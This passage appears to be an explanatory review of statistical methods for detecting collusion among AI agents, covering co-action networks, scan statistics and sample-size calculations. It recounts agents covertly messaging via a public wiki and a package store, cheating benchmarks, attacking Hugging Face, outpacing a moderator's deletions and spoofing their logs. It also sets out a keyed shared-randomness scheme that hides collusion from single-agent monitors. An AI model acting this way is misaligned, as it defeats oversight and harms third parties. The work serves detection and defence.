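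Most shared actions are uninformative, so analysts give more weight to rare ones. A common weight is the negative natural logarithm of the share of agents that take the action. If two agents both open a project's instructions, which 90% of agents open, the weight of the line between them rises by 0.1. If both open a file that only 1% of agents open, it rises by 4.6.

A handful of busy pages can still determine the shape of the whole network, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A page that ten agents edit produces 45 pairs, and a page that 342 agents edit produces 58,311. Dropping the busy pages solves that problem but also hides any collusion on them.

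Co-action networks are also better at detecting colluding agents that copy each other than those that divide up the work, because agents that divide up the work may share almost no actions. To find such agents, an analyst can link agents by their messages or by the flow of tasks between them.

Two detectors from 2025 use graphs of this sort. GUARDIAN represents a discussion as a graph that changes from round to round, learns to reconstruct it, and flags the agents and messages that it reconstructs badly. Its developers tested it on discussions of benchmark questions in which agents hallucinated or an attacker planted errors in an agent or a message. These tests measure how well it finds errors as they spread, but an agent can pass on an error without colluding. SentinelAgent uses a language model to look for suspicious steps, links and paths in a graph of what the agents did. Its developers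 list collusion among its targets, but they evaluated it with two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's multi-agent system Magentic-One, which cannot establish a false-alarm rate or power.

### Searching for a group nobody has named

Epidemiologists use scan statistics to find clusters of disease when they don't know beforehand where a cluster will be. The analyst scores every candidate group and keeps the highest score. If a group has c suspicious events where e would be normal, and c is larger than e, a common score is

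score = c · ln(c/e) − (c − e)

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the count is under a raised rate than under the normal rate, assuming events follow a Poisson distribution.

Suppose each pair in a team of ten agents would normally share 1.33 rare actions, but one pair shares five, for a score of 2.9. Adding a third agent makes three pairs, which together share 12 rare actions where four would be normal, for a score of 5.2. The original pair has the higher ratio of actual to normal sharing, but the scan picks the trio because it provides more evidence.

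A trio chosen in advance would share 12 or more rare actions by chance only 0.09% of the time. But ten agents form 120 trios, so up to 11% of honest teams would contain at least one trio that shares that many. To account for searching all the trios, the analyst simulates many honest teams, records the highest score in each, and compares the real team's highest score with those. The false-alarm rate then applies to the whole search instead of to each trio.

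The number of episodes needed to detect an unknown colluding group grows slowly with the number of possible groups. By a standard approximation with a Bonferroni correction, searching all 1,013 groups in a team of ten takes about 3.6 times as many episodes as testing one named group, for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. For a team of 30, which has about a billion groups, the factor is only 8.7. Computing time becomes the bigger obstacle, because nobody can score every possible group among 1,000 agents. Analysts therefore restrict the search, for example to agents that were active in the same hour or are already linked in a co-action network, and miss any group outside those limits.

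The scan also has the weaknesses of the count it uses. If honest agents share rare actions because their tasks are similar, the highest-scoring group may just be the agents with the most similar tasks.

### The German wiki

OpenAI gave many agents a timed research task in which each had to answer a series of questions, usually five, with information from the web. The agents were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them, yet they found a way to write to old wikis. According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, agents made test edits on one wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links on another, DSEWiki, on May 24. DSEWiki is a German wiki for programmers that had seen about 20 edits in ten years.

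Many agents had questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer could save a later agent most of the work. Agents asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Over about six weeks, they posted roughly 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names.

The wiki's volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and removed them. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19 they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup pages whose names started with ZZZ. The moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). The posts almost stopped on June 22, a day after visits from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI. The moderator took about five more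 weeks to repair the wiki.

A count of edits per day would have flagged DSEWiki immediately, but only if someone had been tracking edits on that site. The researchers who exposed the incident, from the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale Collective, found it another way. According to their report, published on September 4, they began looking for AI agents on the internet after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to when it was only supposed to read. Among other answers, it suggested early wikis and named the type of wiki software that DSEWiki appears to use. The researchers therefore found the incident by guessing the channel, a step that outlier analysis is supposed to make unnecessary.

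Once volunteers knew what to look for, they kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported within a week.

On September 4, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to Mint. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites. In the statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already described publicly. Reuters had reported that officials knew of the incident for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

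OpenAI also said the field had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. On September 16 it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected behavior. Two of them resemble the wiki case, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette*. In one, separate copies of a model left each other messages in an internal code repository. In the other, agents that could not open each other's files exchanged them through public file-hosting sites. Nobody had told them to do this or explicitly forbidden it.

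OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

### Counting edits to the same page

The Nightingale Collective published the wiki's logs, which gave researchers a rare chance to try statistical methods on collusion that nobody had staged. The agents' messages leave little doubt that they cooperated, so researchers can use the logs to test which statistics detect it.

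Murtuza built a co-action network from edits to the same page within 24 hours. His first test mistakenly left out every pair of edits by the same agent. He discovered the error because the number of cross-agent pairs exactly matched the total.

For the corrected test, he formed the pairs without looking at who had made the edits. He left out agents with fewer than five edits and eight very busy pages. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) came from two different agents. The share was higher when he shuffled the agents' names. Agents therefore followed up their own edits more often than expected by chance, mostly because single agents built long pages of links in one sitting.

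Murtuza cautions that this test has limited power to detect moderate clustering between agents. The test covered 6,467 edits by 606 agents. If every agent had made the same number of edits, two edits picked at random would come from different agents 99.85% of the time, so shuffling the names would give about 40 same-agent pairs out of 27,162. The real data contained 3,110. Cooperation could have raised the cross-agent count by at most about 40 pairs above chance, and only if agents almost never edited the same page twice in a day. The test was therefore almost unable to detect agents working together, though it could easily detect agents working alone in long sessions.

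The P values do not show how large either effect is, because both are the lowest the tests could return. Murtuza used 2,000 shuffles, so the minimum is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, for the faulty one-sided test and 2/2,001, or about 0.001, for the corrected two-sided test. He also got 0.001 at all four activity thresholds he tried, from one edit to ten, but a modest effect and an enormous one can both produce that value. The share of cross-agent pairs is more informative, and it fell from 94.4% at the lowest threshold to 78.7% at the highest.

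A few pages can account for most of the pairs in a network. Including the eight busy pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so they supplied 95% of the total. One of them, apparently the wiki's front page, had 2,327 edits from 342 agents. Murtuza first removed these pages from his whole analysis, then realized that he had thrown out some of the most important evidence, because the agents had repeatedly vandalized the front page and the moderator had restored it at least nine times. In the final version he left the busy pages out of the network but kept them in the rest of the analysis.

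A similar problem arises when analysts drop agents with little activity, as they often do because those agents' features are noisy. Murtuza's five-edit minimum, together with his exclusion of busy pages, reduced 3,102 agents to 606. In his first version, he applied the minimum before looking for agents that restored deleted pages, though many of those agents appeared only once or twice. When he later linked the records correctly, he found 62 restorations by 53 agents, all of pages that the same moderator had deleted.

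### Finding the right words

The first search for messages failed for a simpler reason. Murtuza searched for ordinary words for communication, such as "message", "reply" and "notify", and found 33 relevant edits among 13,692. The count stayed at 33 when he added 3,175 edits he had previously excluded, including those to the front page, where much of the conversation took place. That made him suspicious, so he read a sample of the edits and found that the agents wrote about a "relay" and a "cohort", referred to questions by round number, and signed off with their names. A search based on this vocabulary found 4,320 edits, about 130 times as many.

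He then checked 132 of the flagged edits, and every one contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. But he sampled only flagged edits, so the check doesn't show how many messages the search missed. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for other sites, where programmers might use "relay" and "timer" in their ordinary work.

Without the vocabulary, the structure of the edits was a poor guide to which ones contained messages. Of the edits, 62% came within a day of another agent's edit to the same page, with no other edit in between. The vocabulary search found messages in 37% of these edits and about 22% of the rest. An analyst who ranked edits by whether they followed another agent's would have done only somewhat better than random selection.

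Murtuza also compared activity on each page in the week before and the week after the moderator deleted it. Pages had 0.6 fewer edits on average afterwards, with a P value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, which he takes as a sign that deletion suppressed activity. The evidence is weaker than the P value suggests. The moderator deleted pages because agents had been editing them, so the week before a deletion would tend to be busy even if deletions had no effect. Nearly all activity also stopped on June 22, probably for reasons unrelated to the moderator. And if an agent moved its content to a ZZZ page, the comparison would count that as a drop in activity.

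A better statistic would compare each agent's behavior with what it would have done alone. For instance, the analyst could treat each agent's run of consecutive edits as a single visit, then measure how often and how quickly a different agent answered a request. Shuffling the times of the visits would show how often this happens by chance. Agents that edit their own pages for an hour would no longer affect the result. But the analyst has to know what a request looks like to build this test, and Murtuza learned that only by reading the posts.

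### When most agents join in

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raises a different problem for outlier analysis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research and published the findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

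OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible, and agents given one looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

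These 1,200 agents were unusual among all the agents that OpenAI had launched, but not among themselves. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. If an analyst had used those agents as the baseline for normal behavior, the few that stayed out would have been the outliers.

The store itself was even more misleading. The part of it that the agents used as their board held the 1.2 million entries that made up the messages and files, plus 18.8 million others. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a sample that over 90% of the others also came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. A detector trained on this record would have treated cheating as normal.

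An operator can avoid this by learning from earlier episodes, but only if the agents were honest in those episodes. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. These agents were meant to be isolated and should not have been exchanging any messages, so a monitor could look for any contact without first modeling normal contact.

The investigators found most of their transcripts through a text search for the board's location together with "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This search produced 1,196 transcripts, and an earlier search for signs of the intrusion brought the total to about 1,300. Neither search selected transcripts by how unusual they were. To estimate how much they had missed, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded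 that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An operator with a second record to sample from could check an outlier detector the same way, though the check cannot find agents that left no trace in either record.

### Who did what for whom

One agent joined the board about ten hours after another agent had set it up, became a coordinator, and handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled at random had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

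A network based on messages would place this coordinator near the center, but one based on shared actions might miss it because it delegated the work. Some agents even ran experiments to get information for the others when doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of finishing their tasks. Measures of how much an agent gained for itself would make such an agent look like a victim of the group or an incompetent loner.

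Timing would also have been hard to use, because the transcripts included only rough start and end times for each run, not the time of each action. The investigators had to reconstruct the action times, and they checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.

Some of the recorded actions were also false, because agents had worked out how to make the log show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contain such fakes. Those found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, and the same technique could make a colluding agent's log look ordinary to an outlier detector.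 Setting up the fakes left visible traces that an operator could search for. An operator could also keep a second log that the agents cannot alter.

### Reading what the detector flags

Even a perfect shortlist is useful only if someone reads and acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report described several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The company missed some of these signs or failed to act on them.

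Reading is also expensive. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI over six days. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covers analyzing the message board. An operator that flagged 1% of a million honest episodes and read each one as thoroughly would spend about $3 million on false alarms.

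The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, often without highlighting what mattered most. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behavior sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

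Using AI readers also created a risk that the readers would collude with the agents they were investigating. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was reading the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

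## The view that behavior cannot separate collusion from shared origins

Cartel screens, regret measures, mutual information and outlier analysis all test for behavior that honest agents would rarely produce. Skeptics reply that honest AI agents can be almost identical before they interact. Reviewers A and B may be two copies of one model. Suppose this model has a 90% chance of approving each of ten of the 20 changes and a 10% chance of approving each of the other ten, for reasons unrelated to the test results. Each copy then approves about half the changes, as A and B did. But two honest copies would agree on 16.4 changes on average, and would agree on at least 16 in 72% of cases, so A and B's 16 matching votes would be ordinary.

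*Too Noisy to Collude?* (2025) points out that tacit coordination is hard to tell from coincidence even with complete price histories. Xu and colleagues make the most developed case that AI agents worsen the problem. They prove that profitable collusion can leave no trace in any one agent's record, and they argue that in a real market the trace it leaves between agents looks the same as lawful behavior.

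### How bidders gain by moving together

When the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, the seller benefits from bids that vary independently, because a low bid from one bidder often coincides with a high bid from another. Bids that rise and fall together remove that benefit, and in the earlier example of two bidders they cut the seller's expected revenue from 2/3 to 1/2. If one bidder instead bids high whenever the other bids low, expected revenue rises to 3/4. When cartel members take turns winning, they profit only because they also bid less competitively, which changes each member's own bids.

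To keep their own bids looking normal, the colluders in Xu and colleagues' scheme coordinate only the part of each bid that public information does not explain. In every round, colluder i computes a score:

score_i = √ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · e_i

Here z is a standard normal random number that all the colluders share, and e_i is one that only colluder i has. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the colluders coordinate. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the score also follows a standard normal distribution for any ρ. Each colluder then converts its score into a bid by matching percentiles. If the score is at the 86th percentile, for example, the unexplained part of the bid is at the 86th percentile of what an honest bidder would add.

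With ρ = 0.64, the shared number z has a weight of 0.8 and each private number has a weight of 0.6. Suppose z is 1 in one round, and the private numbers are 0.5 for one colluder and −1 for the other. Their scores are 1.1 and 0.2, which are at the 86th and 58th percentiles. The shared number raised both scores by 0.8. Over many rounds the scores correlate at 0.64, but each colluder bids at every level exactly as often as it would if it were honest.

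The colluders do not need to send messages during the auction. Each can compute z by applying a pseudorandom function to the round's public number and a secret key. The output looks random to anyone without the key. Copies of one model might not need a key, because they may react to the same public data in similar ways.

Bidders whose bids move together win less often, so the seller's loss is not always the colluders' gain. In one simulation, five colluders competed with four outsiders. Coordination cut the colluders' share of wins from 56% to 46%, but their total profit still rose. That profit can fall if the outsiders' bids don't vary. Suppose two colluders value the item at 1 and bid uniformly between 0 and 1 against an outsider who always bids 0.9. They earn a combined 0.0093 per round if they bid independently and 0.0050 if they bid the same amount.

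### The one-line proof

Because the colluders use a new z in every round, A's scores are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, just as they would be if A were honest. A's whole history therefore has the same distribution whether or not A is colluding. If a monitor reads only that history, any test it runs has power equal to its false-alarm rate, however long the history is.

The proof covers tests for high prices and tests for patterns over time. Xu and colleagues say every empirical method they know of for detecting algorithmic collusion compares one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark, so all of them would miss this scheme. They don't claim every possible test would fail, and they name Chassang and colleagues' screens as an exception.

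The proof also assumes that the monitor cannot work out z. If the colluders took z from something in the log without using a key, the monitor could check from A's history alone whether A's bids followed z.

### Regret that hides in honest noise

The regret audit of Hartline and colleagues also examines one agent at a time, but it measures how much profit the agent gave up, so it needs a separate argument. In Xu and colleagues' model, a colluder gives up some profit. If the shared number raises its partner's bid by 0.10, the colluder would profit most by raising its own bid by 0.05, but the scheme makes it add the full 0.10.

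But an honest bidder whose bids are noisy loses even more profit. If noise adds 0.10 to its bid, it is 0.10 away from its best bid, while the colluder is only 0.05 away. The lost profit grows with the square of the distance, so the colluder loses about a quarter as much. In the paper's calculations, independent bidders lost 0.0193 per round and almost perfectly coordinated ones lost 0.0047, so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluders.

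This holds only if the unexplained part of honest bids is noise. It could instead reflect private information, such as an order that only one bidder has received. Honest bidders would then be responding well to what they know and have little regret, so an auditor could set a stricter limit on regret and catch the colluders. Xu and colleagues checked their result numerically for several kinds of market, but they have no general proof, and their market data do not show how much of the unexplained variation is noise.

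### Sixty agents in one auction

Xu and colleagues tested whether language models coordinate in this way by accident. They gave three different prompts to each of 20 models from 19 developers, which made 60 agents. The agents bid on the same 200 made-up orders, each with six features such as size and urgency. They bid at five sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's choice of words is.

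The researchers then predicted each agent's bids from the six features, their squares and their products. They measured how strongly the prediction errors correlated between agents.

| Temperature | Two copies of one model | 95% interval | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | +0.002 |
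| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.3, the unexplained parts of bids were correlated between copies of one model but not between different models. The correlation was very weak, at 0.053. If the unexplained parts are normally distributed, a correlation of this size between two equally strong agents lowers the expected winning bid by about 1.5% of the standard deviation of those parts. An analyst would need about 2,800 rounds to detect it in a single pair with 80% power. The experiment could detect it with 200 rounds only because it averaged over 60 pairs.

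The interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures. The average also combines results that vary widely by developer, from +0.17 to −0.05. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The evidence that the link weakens as temperature rises is stronger. A test that shuffled the temperature labels within each developer gave a P value of 0.002.

The correlation also depends on which features the analyst accounts for. Accounting for only two of the six features gave a correlation of 0.110 at 0.3, about twice the 0.053 found with all six. Much of the higher figure was therefore a shared reaction to the omitted features. The remaining 0.053 probably also comes from a shared reaction to the orders, one that the predictions failed to capture. Two separate calls to a model do not share random numbers, so the two bids should be independent once the prompts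 and the order are fixed.

### Shared mistakes

Other studies have found much stronger links, even between models from different developers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts correlate because all competent models move toward the same correct answers, whereas an auction has no correct bid.

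However, Spiro's figure is weak evidence that the models think alike. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the errors on a question all contain the same outcome. If two forecasters picked unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 40% of the questions resolved as yes, their errors would still correlate at 0.86.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, much as Wesolowsky did with exams. The study covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than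 others, but it still makes honest agents harder to tell from colluders.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An exam-copying test would have flagged the pair. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

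Most of this similarity may come from the question rather than from any further link between the agents. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Different models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. But subtracting a model's average error on each question left the errors of two copies almost independent, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. A monitor that can measure how an honest copy responds to each question can therefore remove most of the correlation that arises without collusion.

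Raising the temperature also makes agents' errors less correlated, but it can make the agents less accurate. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran copies of Llama 3.1 8B on questions with one right and one wrong answer. As they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 to 1.5, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54 to 0.21. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 69% at first, but dropped to 62% at the highest setting.

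### Synchronized by a record number

Current models can make the same choice because of something as trivial as a shared identification number. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four and did not let them communicate. Each agent chose whether to participate in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. When all four agents in a group received the same random identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, about 20% of groups would have been. The average participation rate stayed about the same as when each agent had its own identifier, so a check on individual rates would not have revealed the effect.

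The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This is very close to the scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, with the identifier serving as the shared random number. But the models' rule has no secret key, so a monitor with the identifiers could discover it from a single agent's log.

Using different developers' models may not solve the problem. In an exploratory comparison on 64 identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, whereas independent choices would have matched 53% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' auction, by contrast, the link between different models was near zero. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently helped, but 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number brought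 the groups close to independence.

### Honest bidders on Ethereum

The skeptics' proof does not rule out tests on pairs of agents, which easily detect the same scheme in simulations where honest bidders are independent. To see how independent real bidders are, Xu and colleagues studied bids on Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Firms called builders assemble possible blocks and bid to have theirs chosen, and intermediaries publish the bids. The data covered 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

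Builders have innocent reasons to bid alike. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) found that their bids closely follow the revenue from the blocks they propose, and one price movement can create profitable trades for several builders at once. The market is also concentrated, with three builders producing about 90% of blocks between October 2024 and August 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026).

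Xu and colleagues removed the part of each builder's bids that public data could explain, then correlated what remained between pairs of builders. After they excluded pairs known to belong to one operator, the threshold that would flag only 5% of honest pairs was a correlation of +0.81. Also excluding pairs that bid at nearly the same time, which may indicate shared equipment, lowered it to +0.50. If honest builders had been independent, a threshold of about +0.026 would have been enough with 20,000 rounds, even allowing for a search through all pairs.

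More data barely lowers the threshold. Among 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common, increasing the number of rounds analyzed from 100 to 3,000 lowered the threshold calculated from shuffled bids from 0.15 to 0.03, because random error shrank. The threshold from the real bids fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. If 5% of honest pairs truly correlate above 0.50, more rounds will measure those correlations more precisely but won't reduce them.

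Colluders could profit while staying below such a threshold. The researchers estimate that five builders with a correlation just under 0.50 could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue, and two could take 0.5%. Pairs above the threshold may be innocent. Five pairs had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, which is how colluders would behave. A screen for collusion would have flagged these pairs first, but each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful.

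The range from 0.50 to 0.81 is uncertain because the researchers could not confirm that the remaining pairs, which they call "lawful-or-unattributed", were honest. They could identify the operators of only nine of the 39 builders in the 24-day data, so some pairs with a common operator probably remain. Before any exclusions, 164 pairs had enough rounds in common, and the top 5% of those is only about eight pairs, so a few hidden partnerships or a real cartel could raise the threshold considerably. But 0.50 is too low if some of the builders that submitted bids together were genuine competitors.

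### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell conspiracy from lawful common control. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the bidders' market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal bidders, so an index of 0.10 corresponds to ten equal bidders.

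The researchers applied this to one day of Ethereum data, taking each bidder's share to be how often it had the highest bid.

| How bidders are counted | Units | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

Grouping by known operator raised the index by 247.5%, and adding the groups based on bidding behavior brought the total rise to 324.5%. A market that appeared to have 15 equal competitors therefore had about four.

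Similar bidding is a fairly good sign of a common operator. The correlation between two bidders' unexplained bids identified pairs with the same operator with an AUROC of 0.951. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.754 to 0.993, because the 24 known pairs came from only six operators. But behavior alone is a poor basis for the count. At one threshold, the grouping split one operator's five identities and merged two other operators that had different labels. The grouping raised the index by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings.

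The same idea can help an operator decide how much weight to give several agents that agree. Begin and colleagues use a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

Here N is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their errors. At r = 0.70, which they measured among honest copies of Llama 3.1 8B, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. At 0.40, their figure for different models, ten are equivalent to about 2.2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged the relation between pairs of sentences, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents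 that share a base model, because adding more agents does not remove their shared errors.

The votes of reviewers A and B correlate at 0.6. If the correlation comes from shared errors rather than the quality of the changes, the two count as 2/1.6 = 1.25 independent reviewers. The operator can then require approval from a third reviewer that works differently, without deciding whether A and B colluded. But if they did collude, the 1.25 figure alone gives the operator no reason to remove them.

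### Finding a fair comparison

Defenders of statistical tests can accept the proof about single agents and still reject the broader conclusion. Block builders do not run on language models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect the two halves of their paper by argument rather than measurement. In their auction, copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.053, and the highest average for any developer was 0.17. Different models had almost no correlation. A test on pairs of agents like these could use a threshold well below 0.50 if it had enough rounds to keep random error small.

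An operator of AI agents also has information that the Ethereum researchers lacked. It knows who runs each agent, which would explain cases like the five pairs with a common operator. It can keep record numbers and other shared inputs from synchronizing the agents. It can also compare A and B with honest copies that have the same roles and prompts, instead of with a mixed population of rivals, partners and duplicate identities.

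A trading experiment shows why the comparison has to match. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents from four model families simulated accounts at live market prices for seven trading days. In each family, ten agents worked in isolation and four other groups of ten could communicate. Every Opus agent bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten in isolation. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second, which a monitor might mistake for collusion even though they had no way to communicate.

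Fayaz and colleagues also measured how often an agent sold a stock within 30 minutes of another member of its group.

| Model family | Isolated group | Four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus | 53% | 62–71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60–83% |

A single threshold of 50% would flag the isolated Opus agents and miss a Grok group that did communicate. But every communicating group sold in step more often than the isolated group from its own family. Communication was permitted, so this result concerns contact between agents, not collusion. The experiment also had only one isolated group per family, so it cannot show how much honest groups vary, which an operator would need to know to set a false-alarm rate.

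The comparison should match the agents' instructions and histories as well as their model. In Barton, Constantakis and colleagues' *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), 3,505 agents using the same Qwen model traded real money for 21 days. They often herded, but they also took opposite sides of trades, and most of the differences in their behavior came from their users' settings and their own portfolios. Honest runs with a generic prompt would therefore give the wrong baseline. Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in monitors that read activations. After they reworded the prompts, a threshold set on staged honest episodes no longer kept its target false-alarm rate.

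If A and B coordinate only through reactions that all copies of their model share, honest copies will agree just as often. No comparison of behavior, even against a perfectly matched baseline, will then distinguish A and B from honest copies. The operator can still reduce the harm by replacing A or B with a model that makes different errors.

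## How many episodes a test needs

Even with a well-matched honest baseline, the operator needs enough data to distinguish A and B's behavior from it. Estimates of how much vary widely. The regret audit needed about 61 million rounds in one example, while counting agreements over only 20 rounds caught 96% of pairs that agreed nine times out of ten. Much of the difference comes from how far the colluders are assumed to depart from honest behavior.

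### One pair, then every pair

For a yes-or-no outcome such as agreement, the number of rounds a test needs is approximately

N = [ (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is how often honest pairs agree, and p₁ is how often colluding pairs do. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time. Similarly, z_β is 0.842 for 80% power.

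Suppose honest pairs agree half the time and colluders agree 60% of the time. The formula gives [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1]², or about 150 rounds.

That many rounds is enough if the operator already suspects one pair. A team of 40 agents contains 780 pairs, and a 5% test on each would flag 39 of them on average even if every agent were honest. With the Bonferroni correction, each pair gets a false-alarm rate of 0.05/780, or 0.0064%. This raises z_α to 3.83 and the number of rounds needed to about 540.

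A high honest baseline can cost far more than a wide search, as these figures for 80% power show.

| Colluders agree | Honest pairs agree 50%: one pair | 50%: all 780 pairs | Honest pairs agree 58%: one pair | 58%: all 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37 | 130 | 100 | 360 |
| 65% | 67 | 240 | 300 | 1,070 |
| 60% | 150 | 540 | 3,700 | 13,300 |

If colluding agents agree in 60% of rounds, a rise in honest agreement from 50% to 58% shrinks the excess a test must detect from ten percentage points to two. The number of rounds needed is inversely proportional to the square of that excess, so the test needs about 25 times as many rounds.

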